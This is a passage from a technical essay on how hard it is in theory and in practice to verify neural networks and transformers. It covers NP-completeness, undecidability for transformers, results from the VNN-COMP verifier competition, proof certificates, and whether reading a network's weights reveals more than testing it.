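This does not help with the 3-SAT network, because the tolerance never affects the answer. Let B contain only the number 1, and let δ be 0.25. If the formula can be satisfied, some output is exactly 1. If it can't, every output is 0, which is more than 2δ away from 1.

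A tolerance also allows results about smooth activations, which curve gently where ReLU has a corner. For some of them, such as tanh, nobody knows whether an exact method can exist. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activations. Their proof replaces each ReLU layer with a few smooth layers that approximate it, using two extra neurons per layer and keeping the total error below the tolerance. GELU appears in many language models, but the theorem does not cover attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

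All of these hard networks have carefully chosen weights, so the difficulty might disappear if the weights changed slightly. Soltanalian tests this mathematically by adding random noise to every weight of a network built from a 3-SAT formula. The noise is typically about 0.0005 in size, while the original weights lie between −1 and 1.

He starts from two kinds of formula: those where some assignment makes every clause true, and those where every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. The difference between their networks' largest outputs and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, but the noise is weak enough that it changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

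So no sound and complete verifier is fast for every starting network, even when its running time is averaged over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. In this result, an adversary chooses the network before the random noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Proving a failure and proving there is none

If a verifier reports that Bollig's network outputs 10.85 on the inputs 10 and 0, anyone can confirm it by running the network once, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it found those inputs. If the verifier reports that the output never reaches 11, a sceptic has to check every row of the table and make sure that no case is missing.

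Verifiers are complicated programs that can contain bugs and rounding errors, so some write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the proof is a tree. At each branching point, one neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the known inequalities into a contradiction.

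For the first row of the table, for example, we know that x₂ ≤ 10 and −x₁ ≤ 0. If we multiply the first inequality by 0.9972 and the second by 0.0048, then add the results and the constant 0.07, we find that the output is at most 10.042, so it can't be 11. The other rows need similar lists.

Some proofs need no branches. In an example from Isac and colleagues, the output is a sum of two ReLU neurons with positive weights. A ReLU neuron never returns a negative number, so the output can't be −1 or less, whatever the rest of the network computes. In the worst case, though, the tree grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Isac and colleagues cut the average size of proofs by 37% to 82% by deleting facts that the final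 argument doesn't use.

A cleverer kind of proof might avoid the tree, but complexity theory gives us reason to doubt that short proofs always exist. The question "does every input in X keep the output out of B?" belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers an algorithm can check quickly when given the right hint. Here the hint is a single input that puts the output in B. Bournez and colleagues show that this question is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class, even for networks of width 4. If every "yes" answer also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they are different, although nobody has proved it.

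A particular network may still have a short proof, as Bollig's does. But unless NP equals coNP, no proof format that is quick to check can provide a short proof for every network that has no failures. This limit also applies to proofs written in terms of features and circuits.

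## How does the difficulty grow with longer inputs and more steps?

The networks in the reachability problem run once, on an input of fixed size. But a neural controller runs repeatedly during a flight, and a chatbot reads texts of many lengths. A failure might appear only after thousands of steps or millions of tokens, so a verifier has to rule out many more possible failures.

### Repeating one network

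Suppose a controller computes its next state from its current one every second, and its designers want to know whether it can reach a dangerous state within an hour. Bournez and colleagues study this kind of question for a ReLU network of width 4 that receives its own output as its next input. An instance consists of the network, a region of starting states, a region B and a limit on the number of steps. The difficulty depends on the limit:

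- If we write the limit in unary, as a row of marks with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete.
- If we write it in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

Complexity theory compares running time with the length of the instance, so it matters how the step limit is written. A limit of 3,600 takes up 3,600 marks in unary but only 12 digits in binary. To check a "yes" answer, an algorithm can take a starting state as its hint and run the network for up to 3,600 steps, which takes an hour at one step per second. With a unary limit, this work grows roughly in proportion to the number of marks, so it counts as fast. Ten more marks add ten seconds. With a binary limit, the work grows exponentially with the number of digits. Ten more digits multiply the number of steps by 1,024, which turns the hour into about six weeks. The hint can grow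 just as quickly, because the starting state stores a Turing machine's whole input in its digits.

We could also line up 3,600 copies of the network to get an ordinary feedforward network of width 4. The unary result is therefore the known result that checking deep networks is NP-complete. In binary, a few digits can specify a network too deep to write out.

Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves a NEXP-complete problem, but they only expect this for NP-complete problems. Bournez and colleagues show that, at each of the three levels, estimating the lowest output to within any error below ¼ is as hard as finding it exactly.

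The results for binary limits and for no limit also need exact arithmetic, because they rely on the Turing-machine simulation. A network that stores its four values in 16 bits each has only 2^64 possible states, so the question without a limit becomes decidable. Bournez and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that the two harder levels disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two states.

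### A small transformer with a very long shortest input

For transformers, the length of the text takes the place of the number of steps. A transformer accepts a text if it gives a positive output at the last token, and the basic question is whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. If an engineer builds the transformer to accept exactly the texts that cause some failure, and it accepts none, then no text of any length causes that failure.

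*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that this question is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers with a simplified kind of attention. In a real language model, each token scores itself and every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging information from those tokens. In the simplified version, called unique hard attention, each token copies information only from the highest-scoring token. If several tokens tie, a fixed rule picks either the earliest or the latest, and the proof uses the latest.

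Their construction makes the transformer check a count. In a small example, the text consists of blocks that each contain a 4-bit number, a letter and a # sign:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

At each # sign, attention finds the previous # sign, and the network checks that the number in front of the current sign is one more than the number in front of the previous one. Adding one in binary turns the 1s at the end of a number into 0s, turns the 0 before them into a 1, and leaves any other bits unchanged, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The network can check this bit by bit. It also checks that the text starts with 0000 and ends with 1111, so it accepts only texts that go through all 16 numbers in order.

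The text contains the count, and the transformer only compares each number with the one before. The shortest accepted text with four-bit numbers has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers it would have about 23 million symbols, although the network would grow only enough to compare 20 bits instead of four.

Bergsträßer and colleagues get a much longer text by arranging the blocks in rows. A new row begins whenever the count returns to zero, so the binary number in each block gives its column. Another attention operation scores each earlier block by how many bits of its number match the current block's. All the earlier blocks in the same column tie for the highest score, and the latest of them is directly above the current block. The transformer can therefore compare each row with the row above it.

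A whole row can now hold one large number, with a single binary digit in each block. If the column numbers have two bits, a row has four blocks and can hold any number from 0 to 15. Suppose the transformer requires the rows to count from the lowest number to the highest. The shortest accepted text then has 16 rows. Ignoring constant factors, the lengths grow like this:

| Bits in the column number | Blocks per row | Rows | Blocks in the shortest accepted text |
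|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 140 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | about 10^311 |

With n bits there are 2^n blocks per row and 2^(2^n) rows, so the length is doubly exponential in n. In the actual proof, the rows record the successive states of a Turing machine that counts. This makes the network larger, but its size is still polynomial in n.

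The rows can record any other computation that fits into 2^n cells of memory. A text that passes every check is a record of a successful computation, so deciding whether such a text exists is as hard as predicting any computation with exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that exponential memory is always enough to decide the question. They translate the transformer into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences such as "every b comes right after an a", and apply a known method for those formulas. They write that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can decide the question in less than doubly exponential time.

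Even the shortest failing input can therefore be far too long to write down, so a failing input no longer works as a hint the way it does for a single ReLU network.

### Does softmax attention behave the same way?

Rounding can turn softmax into hard attention. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that in a common 32-bit number format, the two are identical if one token's score is at least 256 higher than all the others. The other tokens' weights are then at most e^(−256), or about 10^(−111). The format can't represent numbers that small, so it rounds them to zero.

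The column check, however, depends on ties. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how, when several tokens share the highest score, rounding leaves an average over all of them. That average doesn't single out the latest token.

*Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tie-breaking rule affects what a transformer can recognise. It studies fixed-precision transformers whose only information about position is that each token attends only to earlier ones. With softmax, these transformers can recognise exactly the same sets of texts as with hard attention that picks the earliest tied token. Picking the latest is strictly more powerful. For example, it lets a token read its immediate left neighbour, which isn't always possible when picking the earliest. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the complexity of deciding whether a transformer accepts any text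 drops to NEXP if every layer picks the earliest tied token.

The shortest revealing text also becomes shorter. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that if two fixed-precision softmax transformers of this kind differ on any text, they differ on one whose length is at most exponential in their size. For some pairs, even the shortest such text is exponentially long. With p bits of precision, a single layer is enough to accept only texts that contain the letter a at least 2^p times. For p = 16, again ignoring constants, that is 65,536 times.

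Deployed models add information about each token's position. Jerad and colleagues suggest that methods that favour recent tokens help approximate the rule of picking the latest one. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave softmax to future work, so their theorem does not settle how hard it is to check deployed models.

### Encoders with and without rounding

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask the same question, which they call satisfiability, about encoders (transformers in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides). They prove that it is undecidable for idealised encoders, which use hard attention and arbitrarily precise numbers.

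Their proof also arranges the text in rows, but the first row has one cell, the second has two, and so on. The encoder works out each token's row and column from its position, and attention compares neighbouring cells. Because the rows can grow without limit, a text can record a computation that uses any amount of memory, so the halting problem applies again. The question stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

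Quantised encoders, which store every number in a fixed number of bits, are easier to analyse. Sälzer and colleagues show that if the signals marking each token's position repeat after a fixed number of tokens, an encoder that accepts at least one text accepts one of at most exponential length. Rounding limits how many situations the encoder can tell apart, so any longer text contains a stretch that we can cut out without changing the answer. Deciding whether the encoder accepts at least one text is therefore in NEXPTIME, because an accepted text of at most exponential length can serve as proof of a "yes" answer. This result covers both softmax and hard attention. If the position signals can follow any pattern, the problem is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

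The proofs of undecidability and hardness depend on hard attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) later proved undecidability for softmax attention too, using transformers with two attention layers and no position signals. These transformers count how often each token occurs and check whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. The result still requires precision that can grow with the length of the text.

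For example, such a transformer can accept a text with x copies of a and y copies of b, where y is at least 1, only if x² = 60y² + 1. The shortest accepted text has 31 copies of a and 4 of b. If we change 60 to 61, the shortest has 1,766,319,049 copies of a and 226,153,980 of b. Mathematicians have a good method for equations of this form, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

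### Failures late in a conversation

If accepting a text counted as a failure, the transformer with the constant 61 would pass every test shorter than about two billion tokens. So even testing a model on every short conversation can miss a failure that appears only in long ones.

For some transformers, testing every text up to a certain length would be enough to establish whether they ever fail. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two softmax transformers with fixed precision and no position signals agree on every text up to a certain length C, they agree on every text. Suppose one is set up to signal its failures and the other never signals a failure. If they agree on every text up to length C, the first transformer never fails.

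The proof describes the pair as a machine with finitely many states that can never return to a state it has left. The machine can therefore change state only a limited number of times, so a text of about that many tokens is enough to reach any state it can reach.

Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C, and the smaller result is enough. For a model with 32 layers, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 16-bit numbers and attention heads that each handle 64 numbers per token, both formulas give more than 10^100 tokens. A particular model's failures may all appear on much shorter inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this if testing stops below C. Yang and colleagues prove that if the attention calculation isn't rounded, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a transformer's size, even for transformers with two layers.

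These theorems cover transformers with any weights, including weights chosen to make prediction hard. Trained transformers also get worse on longer inputs, though not necessarily because of anything like a hidden counter. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers that learned a task on short texts still worked on texts three to twelve times as long, but eventually got worse. In another experiment they cite, models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

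### What a context window changes

Satisfiability is decidable even for the idealised encoders once a context window limits the length of the text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is then NP-complete if we write the limit in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if we write it in binary, for the same reason as for the limit on steps.

Unary is the more natural choice for a context window, because anyone who offers a million-token window must already be able to run the model on a million tokens. A failing text then works as a hint again, because an algorithm can check it by running the model on it. The work in each layer grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

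In a conversation, the model writes part of the text, so a given text might never come up. The hint should therefore consist of the user's messages and the random numbers that the software uses to choose tokens. The checker runs the model token by token and confirms that the conversation leads to the failure. This takes at most one run per token, so the total time is still polynomial in the length of the window.

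A failure cannot occur if it needs a longer text than the window allows. In the counting example, each block consists of its column number, one more symbol and a # sign. With 3-bit column numbers, the shortest text the transformer accepts has about 10,000 symbols, which fits in a window of a million tokens. With 4-bit column numbers, the shortest has about 6.3 million symbols, so the transformer accepts no text that fits in the window.

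A context window removes the undecidable and EXPSPACE-hard versions of the problem, but the remaining search is NP-complete in the worst case. Its result also holds only for that window. If a company doubles the window without changing the weights, the model can receive longer texts that the old proof does not cover.

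## How large are the networks that verifiers can check?

Checking one of the aircraft networks case by case could require solving up to about 2 × 10^90 linear programs. Katz and colleagues' original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, taking at most 116 seconds per question. The winning tool often needed only about two seconds. Such tools analyse whole regions of inputs at once, and split a region into cases only where that analysis is too imprecise.

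### Ranges instead of exact values

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation for ordinary programs in the late 1970s. It replaces each exact value in a program with a simpler description guaranteed to include it, such as an interval. A verifier starts with an interval for each input and calculates an interval for every neuron, layer by layer, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. If the final interval contains no bad output, no combination of inputs within the starting intervals causes a failure. If it does contain one, the verifier can't tell whether a failure is possible, because the network may never produce that value.

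The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals 0 for every x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term between 0 and 1 but doesn't track that both terms come from the same x. It therefore allows the difference to be as low as 0 − 1 or as high as 1 − 0, and returns the interval from −1 to 1.

Splitting the region at x = 0 makes the interval bounds exact for negative x, where both terms are 0 and so g(x) is 0. For positive x, each term still lies between 0 and 1, so intervals still give −1 to 1. But ReLU(x) equals x there, so a verifier that stores the expression x instead of its range can compute x − x = 0, which is also exact.

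Linear expressions help even without a split. When a neuron's input z can be positive or negative, ReLU(z) is not linear, but we can bound it between two lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least az, for any slope a from 0 to 1. Passing such lines through the network is called bound propagation. With a = ½, it shows that g(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½ and at least −½, which halves the range.

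It does better on the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Adding the two upper lines gives (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which is the largest output, whereas separate intervals gave 2. The lower bound depends on the slopes of the two lower lines. If the slopes are equal, the lines cancel and the bound is 0, which is also exact, but slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −1. Good verifiers therefore adjust the slopes in small steps, much as training adjusts weights, to make the bounds as tight as they can.

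### Splitting into cases

A verifier doesn't need to split a neuron whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero, because that neuron is either always active or always inactive. If k neurons could still be either, the verifier may have to check 2^k cases.

Suppose a network has 20 inputs between −1 and 1 and adds up 20 copies of g, one for each input. The total is always 0, but the lines only give an upper bound of 20 × ½ = 10. Splitting one input at zero makes the bound on its copy exact and lowers the bound on the total by ½. To prove that the total never exceeds 5, this verifier has to split ten inputs, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 cases. To prove that the total stays below ½, it has to split all 20, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 cases. The method needs these splits because it never compares the terms, so it misses that they cancel. The number of cases depends on how many neurons are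 undecided and on the gap between the claimed bound and the true maximum.

Verifiers organise these splits using a method called branch and bound. Most first search for a failing input by following the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest. If they find none, they compute bounds for the whole region. If those bounds are too loose to rule out a failure, they split on a neuron or an input and compute new bounds for each part. They drop the parts where the bounds rule out a failure and keep splitting the rest until no parts are left, they find a failure or time runs out.

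The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, runs this process on a graphics processor. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for extra variables that carry the information from each split into the bounds. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, instead treats the network as linear equations and ReLU conditions. It solves the equations with linear programming and splits a neuron only when it cannot otherwise satisfy that neuron's condition. This approach uses the constraints more fully but is harder to speed up on a graphics processor.

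The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for failures and propagates bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 failures, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. But it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so bounds alone were not enough for most of the proofs.

### The results of the 2026 competition

In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets. These contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first. It proved 59% of the properties, refuted 35% by finding a failing input, and gave no answer on 6%. One of its answers was wrong. Its results varied widely between sets:

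| Problem set | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable in a range of situations | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the right label | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image keep its label | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
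| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | Same | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | Same | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Most of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Bollig explains that nobody checks the more obvious property, that the network recognises every dog, because stating it would require an exact definition of which pictures show a dog, and with such a definition a neural network would probably be unnecessary.

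A large network such as VGGNet16 can be checked if the input region is small enough. Some of VGGNet16's 18 properties let only a single pixel vary, though others let all 150,528 input values vary. The ViT networks are almost 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their properties remained undecided.

These percentages do not describe typical networks, because the people who propose problems choose networks and time limits that give the tools a chance of succeeding. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, they also removed cases that simple bound propagation could prove. A better guide to ordinary cases is an experiment on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN tried to check 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 tasks overall, and on 14% for one classifier.

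That training lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, one of the classifiers labelled 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. A classifier trained for a permitted change to each colour value four times as large labelled only 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35%.

A reported proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. α,β-CROWN gave its wrong answer on a set whose designers had hidden failures from gradient search. Another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so an output very close to the limit may fall on either side of it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "no failure" answer. Users could then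 check answers from tools such as the second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

### Transformers and language models

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies values that all depend on the same input, and softmax then combines the results. The ViT set therefore uses two small image transformers, one with two layers and one with three, and replaces one of their standard operations with a simpler one. Each property allows every colour value in a 32-by-32 image to change by up to 1/255 of its full range.

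A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the test set's designers had removed every image for which they could find a failure, so a program that always answered "proved" could have got the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

The largest result of this kind for language models comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked with GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They fixed one text and converted its tokens into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes with. They claim that the model's most likely next token stays the same however each number varies within a tiny range.

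Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region therefore contains only one real text, and no text produces its other points. Their certificates for the whole model are also weaker than a full proof, because they rely on an error estimate from samples, doubled for safety. An extensive search found no counterexample. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, and a search found no counterexample in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

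In SafeNLP, a language model turns sentences into embeddings, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies them, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence. A failing point in that box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refutations can't be counted as 662 misclassified sentences. The proofs don't cover rewordings whose embeddings fall outside the box.

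*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles far larger models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, by solving a different problem. Given one prompt and a program that checks whether a response is acceptable, it bounds the probability that the model's response passes. It builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one, running the model once for each extension. If the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 0.70 and those that fail have 0.05, the true probability of passing lies between 0.70 and 0.95, whatever the unfinished responses turn out to be.

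These bounds are sound and cover every random choice the model could make after that prompt. With the same budget, the method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did. But because it is dynamic analysis, which relies on running the model, it proves nothing about untried prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues use a sample of prompts to give statistical guarantees for a whole distribution. They write that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible because of the models' size.

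Companies rarely publish the size of their most advanced models, but the largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. That is about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and more than 10 million times as many as the ViT networks. The gap between the inputs a certificate covers and the inputs a model can receive is much larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens can hold about 10^5,000,000 different texts, and each GPT-2 certificate covers one text.

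### Do verifiers work as well as SAT solvers?

SAT solvers, the programs that search for a satisfying assignment, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Chip makers, for instance, solve formulas this large to check that two circuit designs compute the same function.

A solver sets one variable at a time and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a new clause that forbids them. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c). If the solver has set 30 unrelated variables and then sets a to true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third. The solver then adds the clause (not a), so it never has to try a = true again with any of the roughly one billion other settings of those 30 variables.

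This works well on industrial formulas because they usually have a lot of structure. Engineers build circuits from modules with few connections between them, so setting one variable often forces the values of many others, and a contradiction usually has a short explanation. Random formulas lack this structure. A solver that handles millions of variables in a chip design can fail on a random formula with a few hundred, if the ratio of clauses to variables is the most difficult one. Nobody has a complete theory of which formulas are easy.

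Verifiers benefit similarly when the input region is small, because most neurons may already have a decided sign, much like variables with forced values. This is one reason they can check the aircraft networks in seconds rather than 10^90 steps. But as the region grows, the neurons' ranges widen and more signs become undecided, even though the weights haven't changed.

Whether a verifier can check a network also depends on how the network is written. If a neuron's output z always lies between 1 and 3, we can replace it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which has the same value but contains two undecided neurons. One of the competition's problem sets, Relusplitter, uses this kind of rewriting to make networks harder to check without changing what they compute. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 instances in the set, but a tool called Bright solved only 68%.

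NeuralSAT, which uses clause learning directly, gave 2,637 correct answers, while α,β-CROWN gave 3,164. So clause learning has not given verifiers the decisive advantage it gave SAT solvers. One likely reason is that a neuron usually adds up small contributions from many others. A contradiction may then depend on dozens of neurons, and a clause that forbids one combination of their states excludes very few cases.

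Another problem set allows a direct comparison with SAT solvers. It translates random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, in much the same way as the proof that reachability is NP-complete. Four verifiers solved all 100 instances, with about 100 seconds for each. A modern SAT solver would typically need a fraction of a second for the original formulas. Two other verifiers, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

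## Does reading the weights reveal more than running the network?

An engineer can build a neuron that outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 on every other. The secret is a key of n bits. The neuron adds the inputs at the positions where the key has a 1 and subtracts the inputs where it has a 0. It then subtracts one less than the number of 1s in the key and applies ReLU. For the key 1011, it computes

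f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2).

On the input 1011 the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Each bit that differs from 1011 lowers the sum by 1, so on any other input the sum is at most 0 and the neuron outputs 0.

If an output of 1 counts as a failure, anyone who reads the weights can read the failing input directly from them, because each weight of 1 marks a 1 in the key and each weight of −1 marks a 0. A tester who can only submit bits and look at the outputs learns far less, since each output of 0 eliminates just one candidate. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes the worst case as an adversary who answers 0 to every query until the last one. A 100-bit key has 2^100 candidates, or about 1.27 × 10^30. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. If the tester stops before finding the key, she can't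 tell this neuron from one that always outputs 0.

The tester has black-box access, and the reader has white-box access. White-box access reveals at least as much as black-box access, because anyone who has the weights can also run the network. But a single neuron is easy to understand, so the example doesn't show that reading the weights helps with networks in general.

### What the tester can submit and see

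The tester's task is easy if she can submit any number, not just 0 or 1. She can set one input to 1,000 and the other 99 to 0. The output is then at least 901 if the key has a 1 at that position, and 0 if it doesn't. One such test for each of the 100 positions reveals the whole key.

Researchers can recover much larger networks by choosing inputs carefully. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an efficient method for fully connected ReLU networks. The method can't recover the exact weights, because some changes to them never affect the output. For example, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and constant term and halve its outgoing weights. Not knowing the exact weights doesn't matter for all-input properties, which depend only on the outputs.

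A more serious limit is the number of queries. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that its method misses some weights that affect the output, because searching every region of inputs where they matter would take too many queries. A rare failure might depend on those weights. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) cites an attack on commercial language models that recovered a model's width and one of its weight matrices, a small part of the whole. Chatbot users can submit only tokens, so they are more like the tester who can submit only bits.

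The tester could also find the key if she could see the neuron's sum before the ReLU, which equals 1 minus the number of wrong bits. She would start with all inputs at 0 and change one bit at a time. The sum rises if the key has a 1 at that position and falls if it has a 0, so 101 runs are enough. But if her tools record only the neuron's output after the ReLU, they show 0 for every input except the key.

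*Weight Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to interpret other networks' weights, makes a similar criticism of interpretability methods that study activity inside a network. These methods are dynamic analysis even when the researcher has every weight, because they describe what a model computes on a given input. They can't detect hidden behaviour unless the researcher knows which inputs to try.

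### Finite versions of Rice's theorem

Complexity theorists investigate whether reading helps in general by studying methods that have to work for every logic circuit. Their results also apply to neural networks, because a ReLU network can simulate any circuit, and a circuit can simulate any network that takes bits as input and rounds its numbers.

Some nontrivial semantic properties of circuits are easy to decide, so the obvious counterpart of Rice's theorem for circuits, that all such properties are hard to decide, is false. For example, "the circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0" is a nontrivial semantic property, and anyone can decide it by running the circuit once.

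Borchert and Stephan (1996), in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, avoided such cases by considering only counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. "No input gives 1" and "an odd number of inputs give 1" are both counting properties. They proved that every nontrivial counting property is UP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in UP, the class of NP problems for which each "yes" answer has exactly one valid hint.

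One such problem is whether a number has a factor below some bound k. If the hint must be the number's complete list of prime factors in order, only one hint is valid. A fast method for deciding any nontrivial counting property would therefore also give a fast way to factor numbers.

*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives sharper versions. If only finitely many counts of inputs that give 1 satisfy the property, as with "at most ten inputs give 1", the problem is coNP-hard. If all but finitely many counts satisfy it, as with "at least 1,000 inputs give 1", the problem is NP-hard. So even if a company would accept up to ten failing inputs, checking whether a network meets that standard is still hard in the worst case.

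In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) kept all semantic properties but changed what counts as trivial. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's description, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it given only black-box access to the circuit and a bound on its size. An efficient algorithm here runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size, and may use random numbers and occasionally make mistakes. They called this conjecture a "scaled-down Rice's theorem", but it is now usually called the Black-Box Hypothesis.

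The hypothesis can be true even if reading is much better than testing on particular networks, so the key neuron doesn't refute it. A counterexample would need one property and one fast method that decides it for every circuit. We can easily decide whether a single neuron ever outputs 1, but nobody knows a fast method that does this for all circuits, including the one that factors N.

### Why the hypothesis is still open

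A proof of the Black-Box Hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could read any circuit and decide whether some input makes it output 1, a problem called circuit satisfiability. A tester that could only run the circuit would still need about 2^n queries, so the hypothesis would be false. Since nobody has proved P ≠ NP, a proof of the hypothesis is probably far off.

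Refuting it also looks difficult. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues conjecture that it is false only if circuit satisfiability is easy. Their argument is simplest for the property "an odd number of inputs give 1". Someone who can only run the circuit has to try every input, because a different output on any one of them would change the answer.

Now suppose that some fast method could decide this property by reading the circuit. We could use it to find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1:

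1. Add random conditions to C, such as "the first, fourth and ninth bits add up to an even number". The new circuit outputs 1 only if C does and the input meets all the conditions.
2. Each condition removes about half of the inputs on which C outputs 1. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that, with the right number of conditions, exactly one input remains reasonably often.
3. Apply the fast method to the new circuit. If exactly one input remains, the method reports an odd number. If C never outputs 1, it always reports an even number.
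4. Repeat with different conditions, and different numbers of conditions, until the chance of missing an input is tiny.

Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to many other properties that can change when the output changes on a single input. An efficient method of determining these properties by reading the circuit would speed up circuit satisfiability enough to contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) points out that if readers and testers are both polynomial-size circuits, the Black-Box Hypothesis holds for counting properties if and only if no such circuits can solve circuit satisfiability.

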